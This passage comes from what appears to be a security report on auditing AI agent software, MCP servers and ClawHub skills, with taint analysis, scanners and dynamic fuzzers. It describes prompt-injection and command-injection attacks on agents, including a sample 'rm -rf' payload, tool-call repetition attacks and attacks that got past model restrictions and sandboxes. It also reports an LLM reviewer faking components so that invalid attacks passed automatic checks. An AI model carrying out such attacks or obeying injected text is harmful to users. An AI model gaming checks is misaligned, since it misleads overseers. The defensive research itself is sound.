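Their own detector, for Windows, also checks which service a program connects to. It combines this with other evidence, such as installed software and the configuration files where users list their MCP servers. In five rounds of tests on one machine, it flagged none of the twins and found each of 12 artificial agents in most rounds. In about one scan in three, it detected an agent that ran only intermittently. If scans are independent, hourly scans would have roughly a 4% chance of missing such an agent throughout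 an eight-hour day. They could easily miss an agent that runs only once, for two minutes.

Canale and Soulis tested their own software on a single workstation, so these results don't show how many agents it would find in a real company. They are more useful for showing what the software misses, such as agents inside WSL 2, a Linux environment within Windows, and MCP servers that a project declares in its own folder. A company could search its code repositories for those server declarations.

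How an employer responds to the agents it discovers affects how many it finds next time. Canale and Soulis's detector shows the user a notice to acknowledge and blocks nothing. They also cite a modelling study in which banning unapproved AI left almost as much risk as doing nothing. The chance of approval gives staff a reason to report agents that they would have good reason to hide if they expected a ban.

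### Downloads and other popularity signals

Once the list exists, the team can review only a fixed number of applications, and that number can quickly become inadequate as a registry grows. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in the 91 days ending on 22 June 2026. A team able to review 6,500 skills could have covered about a fifth of the registry in March but only a tenth in June. Most of the growth probably came in the first month, because *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) had already counted 66,157 skills on 20 April.

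The obvious order is by downloads, which at least covers the applications with the most users first. The most-downloaded tenth of ClawHub's skills accounted for 46.93% of all downloads. That tenth contains 6,518 skills, which one person could review in about 1.6 years at half an hour each. The other 58,657 listings would remain unreviewed.

The benefit of each review falls quickly within that tenth. The top 1%, or 652 skills, accounts for 21.36% of downloads, and reviewing it would take one person about two months. The next 5,866 reviews add only 25.57 percentage points, so each covers on average about a seventh as many downloads as a review in the top 1%. The less popular half of the registry has 18.79% of the downloads, which is still nearly 12 million.

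Popularity indicates how many people a bad skill could harm, but not whether it is bad. Kraishan found practically no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of problems the scanner reported. The rate of serious flags was lower in the most popular tenth of servers, at 7.5%, but it was highest, at 18.6%, in the second-least popular tenth rather than the least popular.

Attackers can also manipulate these numbers. Li and colleagues report that the attackers who put more than a thousand malicious skills on ClawHub in a February 2026 campaign inflated downloads and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones. If reviewers start at the top of the rankings, this could lead them to examine the malicious skills sooner. An attacker who wants to avoid review would do better to publish many skills with a few downloads each.

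User feedback is too rare to help much. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had any comments.

They also tested whether seven simple metadata features could predict which skills would still be on ClawHub at a later crawl. The features included downloads, stars, the number of versions and whether the skill contained scripts. Skills with more downloads were less likely to stay listed in the March data but more likely to in the June data. Among the June skills that already existed in March, however, all seven features, including downloads, were negatively related to staying listed. Much of the apparent pattern came from the mix of old and new skills.

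A triage formula fitted to the March data would have weighted downloads in the wrong direction by June. A skill that is still listed may also be malicious but not yet detected. Any formula built on metadata needs retesting as the registry changes, preferably against the results of completed security reviews.

### Privilege and exposure

Another option is to start with the skills that could do the most damage. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 readable skills for signs of twelve privileged capabilities, such as running shell commands, using credentials or deleting data. They found at least one sign in 85.06% of them, so a queue of all "privileged" skills would still include most of the skills. Requiring four or more signs reduces it to 25.25%, or about 16,200 skills. Selecting by type of capability can shorten the queue much further. Signs of shell commands appeared in 58.08% of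 the skills, but signs of destructive actions appeared in only 1.61%, or just over a thousand.

These are only signs, because the detector matches text patterns and its developers haven't yet measured its accuracy. One pattern is a web address, so a link to a help page might count as network access. Another 851 skills had no text that the detector could evaluate. They belong in a separate queue, since leaving them out would treat them as harmless.

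Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, found that ranking skills by what their developers declare doesn't work. Only 770 of 6,061 skills declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what their files could do, so a reviewer has to look at the contents.

A third way to order the applications is by exposure, meaning who can reach them. This works best for remote servers. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 464 servers, of which 106 offered tools to anyone without credentials on 21 July. Starting with those 106 would cut the first queue by more than three quarters, and the danger is easy to explain to a maintainer. But this kind of exposure does not help rank skills or local servers, where an attack usually arrives in a web page or file that the agent reads.

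Several factors can be combined into one score. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) scanned 222 MCP repositories and matched each weakness to public databases of software weaknesses and known attacks. It then scored each repository using those databases' ratings of likelihood and impact. Most of the repositories fell in the High or Very High bands. A team with time for only 20 reviews couldn't use those bands to choose which 20, but it might be able to use the underlying scores.

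For malicious skills, the publisher is probably a better lead than any of these scores. Li and colleagues report that twelve accounts were behind the February campaign and one of them published 677 of its skills. A reviewer who confirms one malicious skill should look at everything else from the same account. For a careless flaw, it makes more sense to search for copies of the same code, whoever published them.

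### What a random sample can show

All of these orders leave most of the registry unexamined. The team needs a random sample to estimate how much harm is in the rest, because it can't learn that from any of these orders.

Suppose a team reviews 300 of ClawHub's 65,175 skills, chosen at random, and finds nothing bad. If 1% of all the skills were bad, a sample of that size would miss every bad one about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The team can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1% by the usual 95% standard, but a rate just below that would mean some 650 bad skills. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean reviews, so lowering it to 0.1%, or 65 skills, would take about 3,000 clean reviews.

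The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every bad skill they read. If they catch only four out of five, 300 clean reviews are still consistent with a bad-skill rate of about 1.25%, or some 810 listings.

The 1% figure is realistic. *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub in April, or 0.95%. Random samples of 300 skills would have contained about three malicious ones on average, and about one sample in 17 would have contained none.

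Pandey and colleagues chose 140 skills at random from those their scan had rated benign and read every file. They found no missed threats, which puts the upper limit on the share of benign-rated skills containing one at about 2.1%. Their collection left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, so the result doesn't describe a whole marketplace.

A finding of zero can also change when a study is repeated. Afsar checked whether MCP servers label their tools to show which ones only read data and which can destroy it. Among 194 servers, every one labelled either all of its tools or none. An earlier run of the same study had found four servers out of 214 (1.9%) that labelled only some. The later run's upper limit for the share of such servers was 1.53%, so the two results are less contradictory than they look.

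The team should finalize the list before drawing from it so that others can check the selection. Afsar sorted the eligible servers by identifier, recorded a hash of the list, and published both the selection program and its seed, the number that determines which items the program picks. Anyone who runs the program with the same list and seed will draw the same 400 servers. This procedure also prevents the team from quietly swapping an awkward application for an easier one.

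The choice of strata, the groups to sample separately, also matters. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 50 servers from the top of the usage ranking, 50 from ranks 201 to 250, and 50 from ranks 1,001 to 1,050. It called the last group the long tail, but in a catalogue with many thousands of entries, a server ranked 1,050th is still fairly popular. A sample meant to represent the long tail has to include the lowest-ranked entries.

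Most review teams will want to combine these approaches. With 1,000 reviews to spend on ClawHub, for example, a team could use 652 for the most-downloaded 1%, 300 for a random sample of the rest, and 48 for following up publishers and copies. At half an hour per review, the plan would take about a quarter of a person-year. The random sample will probably turn up fewer problems than 300 targeted reviews would, but it is the only part of the plan that can be used to estimate how common problems are in the 64,175 skills left unreviewed.

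### Deciding what to review again

An old review may no longer apply, so part of the budget has to go to repeat checks. Concentrating those checks on the entries that have changed most often can miss most of the entries that change next. Bharti tested this approach on server descriptions in the official MCP registry, using 120 snapshots from April to July 2026. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most caught only about 20% of the servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had any earlier changes to rank them by. The 20% also leaves out servers that joined the registry after the ranking, which accounted for about half of all the description changes.

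Bharti recommends checking a description again whenever its hash changes, which happened about 39 times a day, and rechecking the full list at regular intervals. For about 19,000 servers, a weekly pass means roughly 2,700 checks a day and a monthly pass about 630. Only software can handle that volume. The descriptions are at most 100 characters long, and a server's tools can change while its description stays the same.

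### How lists mislead

Deleted entries are easy to overlook because later crawls don't include them. Of the 627 malicious skills that *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed in the April snapshot, only 23 were still identifiable on ClawHub by 15 July. A team that first crawled the registry in July could have found at most those 23, and might have concluded that malicious skills had always been rare. The removals help new users, but people who installed the other 604 may still have them. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) excluded 2,067 of 13,564 relevant skills from its final dataset because their repositories no longer existed. For a security inventory, it's better to keep such entries and mark them as removed.

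The version in use may also differ from the one on the list. Kraishan examined 72,606 version records in the official registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store them, so a server can gain a dangerous tool without any change to its entry. At least half of the servers that changed what they advertised first did so on the day they appeared. Before publishing a result, a reviewer should check that the version and hash still match the copy they read.

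Sometimes the list is out of date before the review begins. Bharti checked 18,543 verdicts from a working scanner and found 747 that applied to descriptions no longer in the registry. In 379 of those cases, the description had already changed when the scanner judged it, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. The operator now blocks judgments based on a copy more than 24 hours old.

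A platform can also withdraw data. ClawHub once kept its skill files in a public repository, but Xiong and Zhang could no longer open it when they tried to update their copy in June. During the study, the site also stopped showing the text of user comments, leaving only the number of comments on each skill. For both the files and the comments, the researchers had to rely on what they had saved in March.

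## Scanning source code for unsafe data flows

Once a team has the code of the applications on its list, it can scan all of it. The usual method for finding careless flaws is taint analysis, which follows untrusted input through a program to check whether that input can reach a dangerous operation. Taint analysis helps much less against deliberately malicious code, because an author can write code that steals files without any outside input.

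### Taint analysis step by step

Suppose a developer has written a small Python tool that lets an agent back up a folder:

```python
@tool
def archive_folder(folder: str) -> str:
    name = folder.strip()
    command = "tar -czf backup.tar.gz " + name
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
    return "Done"
```

The first line offers the function to the agent as a tool. A scanner can then analyse it in five steps:

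1. Mark the sources, the places where untrusted data enters. Here the source is `folder`, because the model fills it in.
2. Mark the sinks. Here the sink is `subprocess.run` with `shell=True`, which runs a piece of text as a shell command.
3. Build the data-flow graph, a map of which values depend on which. `folder` feeds `name`, `name` feeds `command`, and `command` feeds the sink.
4. Search the graph for a path from a source to a sink with no sanitizer on it. A sanitizer is an operation that makes input safe, and this function has none.
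5. Report the path, with the line numbers of the source and the sink.

This finding is a real flaw. If an attacker gets the model to pass `photos; rm -rf notes`, the shell archives the photos and then deletes the notes.

The developer could wrap the name in `shlex.quote`, a Python function that makes the shell treat a piece of text as a single word. That stops this attack, and the scanner no longer reports the path. However, the name can still be unsafe for `tar`, which would read a name that begins with a dash as an option, and some of its options run other programs.

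The graph also lets a scanner dismiss harmless code. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that contain the same shell command. One passes the agent's input to the command, another first overwrites the input with a constant, and the third checks the input against a list of allowed values. A scanner that searched only for dangerous calls would flag all three. Cui's analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories but could trace an input to only 41% of them. Some of the rest are harmless, and others probably have paths that the analyser couldn't follow.

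### Why general scanners miss agent code

General scanners usually fail at the first step, finding the source of untrusted data, because they don't treat a model's output as untrusted. Their rules usually look for a web request, but `archive_folder` never handles one and gets its argument from the model. A scanner that matches patterns may still warn about `shell=True`, but without a source it can't show that an attacker could control the command.

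A scanner should treat every tool argument as untrusted, even when it comes from a well-behaved model. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) wrote out a tool call in the format an agent framework expects and asked the model to repeat the text. The framework then ran the repeated text as a real call, with the attacker's arguments. This worked in all six frameworks they tried.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* lists other sources that scanners need to track in agent software, including retrieved documents, tool results, stored memories and skill metadata, and its sinks include prompt templates and the code that loads skills. The paper presents 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, based on 229 published flaws in OpenClaw, and tests them on 217 flaws published later. With the new rules, Semgrep's sensitivity rose from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%.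 The scoring was generous, since any finding in a file that the eventual fix changed counted as a detection.

The extra detections came with many false alarms. On the current OpenClaw code, Semgrep with the new rules produced 3,473 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take most of a person-year for this one application. The researchers inspected 50 findings from the two scanners and judged only six to be real matches for the pattern the rule described. All six came from narrow rules, such as one for code that fetches an outside web address, and none from the rules that fired most often. Many of the broad rules classify a variable as attacker-controlled based on its name, so they also flag trusted settings with similar names.

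### Agent Audit

*Agent Audit*, published in March 2026, describes a scanner built for agent applications. It contains four specialised scanners:

- The Python scanner performs the taint analysis. It recognises 12 ways of declaring a tool and treats function parameters, model replies and web requests as sources. It also flags user input that a developer has inserted into a system prompt.
- The secret scanner searches for passwords and access keys with more than 40 text patterns. It discards strings that don't look random enough to be real keys.
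- The configuration scanner reads nine formats of MCP configuration file. For example, it flags a server that has access to too much of the disk or comes from an unverified source.
- The privilege scanner looks for excessive rights, such as administrator commands that require no password.

A shared engine sorts the results under 57 rules, removes duplicates and gives each finding a confidence score. A score of at least 0.92 puts the finding in the "block" tier, at least 0.60 makes it a warning, and at least 0.30 makes it information only. The scanner suppresses anything lower.

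A finding inside a tool starts with a score of 0.90, so `archive_folder` would produce a warning. The same code in an ordinary function starts at 0.55 and would be reported only as information. A sanitizer multiplies the score by 0.20, which lowers the tool's finding to 0.18 and hides it.

That is reasonable for `shlex.quote`, but the scanner reduces the score equally for `isinstance`, which only checks a value's type. If the developer of `archive_folder` added a check that `folder` is a string, the attacker's text would pass. The command would be just as dangerous, but under these weights the warning would disappear unless another adjustment raised the score.

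The taint analysis also doesn't follow data from one function to another. If `archive_folder` passed the name to a helper that ran the command, the scanner would find no complete path inside the tool. It could still flag the helper, whose parameter counts as a source, but probably only as an informational finding because the helper isn't a tool. The scanner checks JavaScript and TypeScript only by matching text patterns, although more than half of the MCP servers in an earlier marketplace survey were written in JavaScript.

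The scanner's developers tested it on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms, for a sensitivity of 95% and a precision of 87%. Semgrep found ten flaws and Bandit eleven, both without false alarms. (The published results for Bandit account for only 37 of the 42 flaws, without explanation.) Much of the scanner's lead came from covering more kinds of problem. Semgrep found none of the ten flaws in MCP configurations and only one of the twelve exposed credentials.

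A benchmark this small can show that the scanner detects kinds of flaw that general tools miss, but it can't establish the scanner's sensitivity precisely. Even if the 42 flaws had been drawn at random, finding 40 would be consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 84% to 99%. They weren't drawn at random, because the people who built the scanner also assembled the benchmark, and several flaws often came from the same sample.

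The benchmark is even less informative about false alarms in ordinary code. There were six false alarms in 22 samples. At that rate, the 39,884 server repositories that Sun and colleagues collected would produce nearly 11,000. The real number could be much higher or lower, because a repository can be far larger than a test sample and most of its code is harmless.

### Turning findings into a risk score

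Reviewers can also use scanner findings to produce a ranking like the one in MCP-in-SoS. For that paper, Kumar and colleagues scanned only Python repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars, which are well outside the long tail. They used CodeQL, Joern (a tool that turns a program into a searchable graph) and, for some repositories, Cisco's MCP Scanner. They had a language model draft 54 Joern queries, then corrected the queries until they ran without errors.

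The formula for the risk of each finding uses ratings from the public databases of weaknesses and attacks:

risk = (likelihood of attack × likelihood of exploit × ways of introducing it) × (severity × number of consequences)

For a flaw that lets users access other people's records by changing an identifier, the calculation is (3 × 3 × 1) × (5 × 3) = 135. Kumar and colleagues report the results on an index with a maximum of 100, on which SQL injection scores 83.3 and missing authorization scores 33.3.

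A repository's overall score is the typical risk of its findings, weighted towards the worst ones, multiplied by log₁₀(number of findings + 1). If the typical risk is 30, a repository with 9 findings scores 30 and one with 99 scores 60. A rule that adds 90 false alarms can therefore double a repository's score.

The scanners produced 15,962 findings, and 191 of the 222 repositories had at least one. Missing authorization accounted for 30.4% of the findings. Of the 191 repositories, 47.6% were in the High band and 18.3% in Very High. These bands are relative to the other repositories in the study, because the final step rescales the scores so that the lowest repository gets 0 and the highest gets 100. Adding one extreme repository could therefore move many of the others into a different band.

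The formula also gives every flaw of the same type the same risk score, wherever it occurs, so the scores don't measure how dangerous a particular application is. Missing authorization can be disastrous on a public server but harmless on one that only the user's host can reach. Kumar and colleagues point out that the weakness behind many prompt injections, in which an attacker gets a server to misuse its privileges, scores only 5, although the damage depends on what the server can reach.

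### Rules for every framework

Even specialised scanners have gaps, because each framework and language needs its own rules. Cui's analyser has adapters for seven families of agent framework, and its tracing is weaker in JavaScript than in Python. Ananto and colleagues wrote a program to extract tools from MCP repositories, and it recognised no tools in 374 of 1,778 repositories. Some of those repositories probably contained no working server, but others may have declared their tools in a way the program didn't cover. If a scanner doesn't recognise a tool, it may report no flaws in it, just as it would if it had checked the tool and found none.

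Rules can also go out of date as frameworks and coding habits change. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, CodeQL with the new rules found 79.0% of the flaws used to write those rules and 75.1% of later flaws. Most of the drop was in command injection, where two rules matched a narrower pattern than the later flaws had. Semgrep's detection rate did not fall. But the later flaws were published within about six weeks, so the test is weak evidence of how well the rules would work after a year.

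The software a scanner depends on can also become outdated. In *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026) ran three academic scanners on 260 JavaScript packages released or updated in December 2025. One flagged four packages and the others flagged none. One scanner relied on a parser that had trouble with some code, and another relied on a tool that didn't support JavaScript features introduced in 2015.

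Language models can take over some of this upkeep. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes an earlier system, IRIS, in which a model reads a repository and proposes its sources and sinks. The system turns these into CodeQL queries, and the model filters the results. The scanner still traces the data, but nobody has to write rules for the framework by hand.

### Language models as reviewers

Ni and colleagues went further and built a reviewer, LLMVD.js, with no taint engine. It uses a language model in four stages:

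1. The first stage searches the package and lists every suspicious place, accepting many false alarms.
2. The next discards places that outside input can't reach.
3. For each remaining place, the model writes down what an attack would require, such as which function to call and with what input.
4. The last stage writes an attack and runs it. An automatic check looks for a specific effect, such as the contents of a planted file.

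The reviewer covers four types of flaw: command injection, code injection, path traversal (reaching files outside the intended folder) and prototype pollution (tampering with the template that JavaScript objects share). Ni and colleagues ran it on public benchmarks, on a private collection of packages with known unsafe paths, and on the 260 recent packages. They then checked the successful attacks by hand.

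| Packages | Total | Flagged | Attack passed automatic check | Attack valid on manual check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public benchmarks | 517 | 494 | 490 | 433 |
| Private collection | 259 | 257 | 256 | 244 |
| Recent npm releases | 260 | 112 | 84 | 36 |

On the public benchmarks, the best academic scanner produced working attacks for 223 packages when given the file to examine, but only 61 when it had to search the whole package. LLMVD.js ran without that hint. The model might have memorized published flaws during training, so Ni and colleagues renamed the variables and removed the comments in 143 benchmark packages. The number of valid attacks fell only from 108 to 107.

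The recent packages are a better guide to an audit because nobody knew in advance which were vulnerable. Among these, fewer than half of the attacks that passed the automatic check were valid. In some of the invalid attacks, the model had replaced part of the system with a fake version to make the attack work, and in others it had called internal code that an outsider couldn't reach. The 36 vulnerable packages also can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are on npm, because the 260 packages were selected for matching suspicious text patterns.

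Small packages suit this method because all of their code fits in the model's input. Of the 17,151 recent npm packages that Ni and colleagues measured, 90% had fewer than 147,026 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), and models at the time could take in at least 200,000 at once. The median MCP server in Hasan and colleagues' study would take up about 10,000. The model can therefore analyze a tool's declaration, its helper functions and the sink together, without a separate rule for each framework.

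The review cost an average of $0.089 per package. At that price, reviewing all 39,884 server repositories would cost about $3,500. The review used GPT-5-mini, a small model from August 2025, so a current model would probably find more.

After the renaming, LLMVD.js missed only one package, lodash, which has more than a thousand files. Without meaningful names or comments to guide its search, the model went through files until it reached its step limit. Malicious authors have more reason than careless ones to remove such clues.

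Larger programs have usually needed a more elaborate approach. In *REPOAUDIT*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an older model five functions containing a known bug, and it reported the same kind of bug almost everywhere. They got better results by giving it one function at a time and following the suspicious value from one function to the next. On 15 projects averaging 251,000 lines, 78% of the reports were correct, at a cost of $2.54 per project.

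Newer models can help with much larger codebases. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used them to find about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines of code. They also relied on fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, but applications in the long tail rarely need such an elaborate approach.

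### Choosing between rules and model review

The most direct comparison of rule-based scanning and AI review comes from the security company Snyk, which sells one of the scanners tested. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on 20 web applications with 108 known flaws. Snyk's rule-based scanner found 89 flaws and a review by Claude Opus 5 found 85, but together they found 101. The scanner took eight minutes for all 20 applications, while the comparable AI reviewers took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours.

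The rules and the Claude reviewers missed different flaws. The rules caught all 11 cases in which a link could send users to an attacker's site, and Opus 5 caught five. The rules found none of the three other flaws, which let users access or change data they had no right to, while each Claude reviewer found at least two. Spotting these three requires some idea of who should be allowed to do what, which is rarely written in code in a form a rule can match.

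The instructions given to a model also affect what it reports. Claude Code's built-in security review excludes one type of flaw and has the model report two others only when it is extremely confident. Opus 5 found 9 of the 20 flaws in these categories with those instructions and 16 with a general audit prompt. A team should read the instructions its review tool uses before treating an empty report as a pass.

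These were ordinary web applications, the kind of code Snyk's rules were written for, and each tool ran only once. Rules without agent-specific sources would probably do worse on the long tail. Ananto and colleagues ran CodeQL on 273 MCP servers and had Claude Sonnet 5 review them. CodeQL flagged 95 servers and Sonnet 5 flagged 119. In the servers the researchers examined closely, most of CodeQL's alerts were unrelated to tool arguments, and many concerned things like what a program writes to its logs.

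For small applications, a sensible plan is to run agent-specific rules on every version and have a model review each new application and each version that changes its tools. The model can also sort through the rules' findings before a person sees them. *ACaM* (2026) divides the work more strictly. Static analysis traces all the data, while the model answers only questions of meaning and can't overrule anything the analysis has established.

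Combining the methods doesn't guarantee a better result, though. Ni and colleagues compared their reviewer, LLMVD.js, with PoCGen, which gives the same model CodeQL's results and a published report of the flaw. On 299 packages, LLMVD.js produced 268 valid attacks and PoCGen produced 253, and LLMVD.js cost slightly less.

### What neither can see

Source code rarely shows how someone will deploy an application. A scanner can read the configuration files in a repository, but it can't determine which account the user will run the program under, whether the program will run in a sandbox, or who can connect to it. Cui reproduced 22 security-sensitive behaviors. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability, and another was awaiting disclosure. Safeguards kept the other 20 from being vulnerabilities under the conditions Cui tested.

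An attacker may not be able to reach an unsafe path in the code through a real agent, because the model may refuse the request, choose another tool or change the argument. In Ananto and colleagues' comparison, VIPER-MCP's static stage flagged 48 servers, but its agent exploited only 11. The others may still be vulnerable, because a failed attempt doesn't prove that no attack exists.

Untrusted text can also cause harm without flowing into the sink. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a certain tool if an email contains the word "urgent". An attacker can trigger the tool by putting that word in an email. Nothing from the email appears in the tool's arguments, so ordinary taint analysis has no data to follow from the email to the tool.

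These scans also miss harmful instructions written in prose, such as the request for the user's private key in the upload tool's description. A language model can read such a description, but it is unlikely to report the request if asked to look only for injection flaws and unsafe file paths.

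## Confirming flaws by running the application

A static scan can show that untrusted input might reach a dangerous operation. A dynamic test runs the application to see whether it does. It works best for flaws caused by carelessness. Malicious code is harder to catch this way because its author can make it act only on a certain date or for a certain user, so a test may not trigger it.

### Why an alert is not yet a vulnerability

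Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, ran an earlier static tool, LLMSmith, on 20 popular agents with web interfaces. Only ten of its 342 alerts were real flaws. At half an hour per alert, a reviewer would spend about 17 hours for each flaw found.

Most of the false alarms had one of three causes. Either users couldn't influence the value that reached the sink, LLMSmith had linked two functions that never call each other because it matched them by name, or the developer had written a check that the tool didn't detect.

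Even a correct alert may not lead to an attack, since the model may call a different tool or change the argument. For example, the desktop agent bytebot has 16 tools with overlapping purposes, so a request to write a file may go to a tool without the flaw.

### What a dynamic test involves

Suppose a scanner has flagged `archive_folder`, the backup tool that puts a folder name into a shell command. A dynamic test of it has four steps:

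1. Build the application in an isolated environment that contains no real data or credentials and can't reach other people's machines.
2. Instrument the sink by adding a hook, a few lines of code that record every command before the shell runs it.
3. Connect a model to the application and send it ordinary requests that should lead it to call the tool. The folder name carries a harmless extra action, such as creating an empty file with an unusual name.
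4. Check the hook's record and look for the file.

If the record shows that the test value reached the shell intact, the flaw is probably real. It is confirmed if the file that the value was meant to create exists. Published studies don't all require the file, so their counts of flaws aren't always comparable.

The evidence should come from the hook and the disk because the agent's account of what it did may be wrong. Even an automatic check needs human review afterwards, as the invalid attacks in Ni and colleagues' npm study showed.

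### VIPER-MCP's two phases

VIPER-MCP, which Sun and colleagues published in May 2026, automates these steps for MCP servers. It covers command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses, such as one inside a company's network.

The first phase analyses the code with CodeQL, tracing tool arguments to any of 367 kinds of sink. An ordinary alert gives only a file and a line, so a tester can't tell from it what to ask the agent for. VIPER-MCP therefore runs a second set of queries to find the function that contains the flagged line and the tool that function belongs to. The phase produces a list of sinks to watch and a list of targets, each with a tool, a type of flaw and a line of code.

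The second phase starts the server, hooks those sinks and connects a stand-in agent. For each target, a model writes four requests in different styles, such as a routine work task or a request to diagnose a fault. After the agent has tried them, another model gives each request two scores out of ten, one for whether the agent called the right tool and one for how far the test value got towards the sink. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the next round rewrites the request but keeps its goal. If it chose the right tool but the value didn't reach the sink, the next round changes only the value.

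One of the flaws was in lanhu-mcp, a server that manages project messages. One of its tools takes a web address, extracts a project number from it and uses that in a file path without checking that it is numeric. In the third round, the agent replaced the test value with an ordinary number. In the fourth, VIPER-MCP put the value inside a properly formed web address, and the value reached the file system. The fifth round produced a visible effect.

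The feedback between rounds makes a large difference. On 130 servers with known flaws, the full system triggered a flaw in 120. When Sun and colleagues had it choose the next request at random instead of by score, it triggered a flaw in only 77.

### The scan of 39,884 repositories

Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers at publication. In all 106 cases, the agent called the intended tool, the test value reached the sink, and a visible effect followed.

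That is one flaw for every 376 repositories, but it doesn't mean the others are safe. The scan covered only three types of flaw, which didn't include weaknesses in authentication or authorization logic. It could also test only servers that started in isolation, and Sun and colleagues don't report how many did. Only about half of the local servers in Afsar's random sample started properly. VIPER-MCP adapts servers automatically and may start a larger share, but the servers that failed to start belong in a separate "not tested" category.

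An independent comparison also suggests that the large scan's count of 106 is low. In Ananto and colleagues' test, VIPER-MCP exploited 4% of the servers, about 15 times the rate in the large scan. The two sets of servers may have differed, and the large scan counted only new flaws, so the gap doesn't show how many flaws that scan missed.

### What the benchmark supports

VIPER-MCP detected 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers, a sensitivity of 92%. However, 67 of the 130 were in the benchmark because VIPER-MCP had already found flaws in them, so detecting them again gives little evidence of how many flaws it misses.

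The other 63 servers are a fairer test because other people reported their flaws. All ten misses were probably among them, since Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover, such as SQL injection, and it couldn't have discovered those itself. In that case, it missed 16% and its sensitivity was 84%. With only 63 servers, the true miss rate for flaws like these could be anywhere from about 8% to 27%.

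Even an 84% detection rate is too high for the long tail as a whole, because Sun and colleagues included only servers they could run. If half the servers in a collection start and the test catches 84% of the flaws in those, it will find about 42% of all the flaws in the collection.

The benchmark also contained 130 servers in which two experts had found no exploitable flaws of the relevant types. VIPER-MCP flagged none of them. By the same rule that applies to a clean random sample, its false positive rate could still be as high as 2.3% (3 divided by 130). Across 39,884 repositories, that rate would produce about 900 false reports, far more than the 106 real ones. The actual rate is probably much lower, because VIPER-MCP reports a flaw only after it observes the test value at a sink.

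Results also depend heavily on the model that writes the attacks. In tests with five smaller models, the number of servers triggered ranged from 0 to 88 out of 130. Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered at most two as the attack writer because it usually refused to write the requests. A team should therefore record refusals separately, so that a server the model declined to attack isn't mistaken for one that withstood an attack.

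### Testing larger agents

VIPER-MCP follows the approach of AgentFuzz, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025 to test stand-alone agents. AgentFuzz starts at each sink and works backward through the functions that lead to it. A model then uses the names of those functions to guess what user request would reach the sink. A component called ElasticsearchPermissionCheck, for instance, suggests a request to search documents with a permission check. If the code accepts only input that contains a certain keyword, AgentFuzz works out the keyword from the code and adds it to the request.

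AgentFuzz tested 828 sinks in the 20 agents and found 34 flaws, all of which were real. Liu and colleagues then replaced the harmless test values with harmful ones on their own machines to see whether the agents' defences would stop them. All 34 attacks worked, although 14 needed extra text to get past the model's restrictions and five had to escape a sandbox.

To look for missed flaws, the researchers read the code around 83 randomly chosen sinks that AgentFuzz had judged safe. Users couldn't control the input to 78 of these, and strict checks protected four more. The remaining one, in an agent called Devika, was vulnerable. Devika stores an attacker's text from one message and passes it to the sink only during the next. AgentFuzz sends one message at a time, so it couldn't trigger the flaw.

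AgentFuzz judged nearly 800 sinks safe. One miss in a sample of 83 suggests that it missed about ten flaws among them, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about 50. With ten misses, AgentFuzz's sensitivity would be 77%. Liu and colleagues report 97%, but they calculated it from only 35 known flaws.

Some flaws appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to fix a bug by searching the web for a patch, downloading one, saving it to a file and running it. Each step is reasonable, but the agent ends up running a stranger's code. Testing any one of these tools alone could miss the problem.

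ChainFuzzer starts with tools that contain sinks and looks for other tools that could supply their input, either directly or through a saved file or database record. It then writes a request meant to take the agent through the whole chain. If the agent takes another route, ChainFuzzer compares the actual tool calls with the intended ones and revises the request. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the intended chain in 27% of runs with the original request and 95% with the revised one.

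Wu and colleagues report 365 flaws in 19 of 20 popular agents, and 302 of them involve more than one tool. This total isn't comparable with VIPER-MCP's 106, for several reasons:

- About a third of the flaws are command injections, which ChainFuzzer counts once the test value influences the command at the sink. It doesn't require a visible effect.
- In 225 cases the attacker is the user. That matters for an agent on a shared server but much less for one on its owner's computer.
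- The bug-fixing example ends with a tool that is supposed to run code. Sun and colleagues exclude such tools, so some of the 365 may be cases of intended power.

Wu and colleagues also don't report any CVEs or confirmation from maintainers.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes the newest of these systems. AgentLens maps an agent's components, their possible weaknesses and the protections around them. It looks for paths from outside text to sensitive operations, then tests each path with a realistic conversation of up to five messages. In five popular coding agents, it tested 70 paths and confirmed 44 flaws, which experts then reviewed by hand. Twelve of the flaws have CVE numbers.

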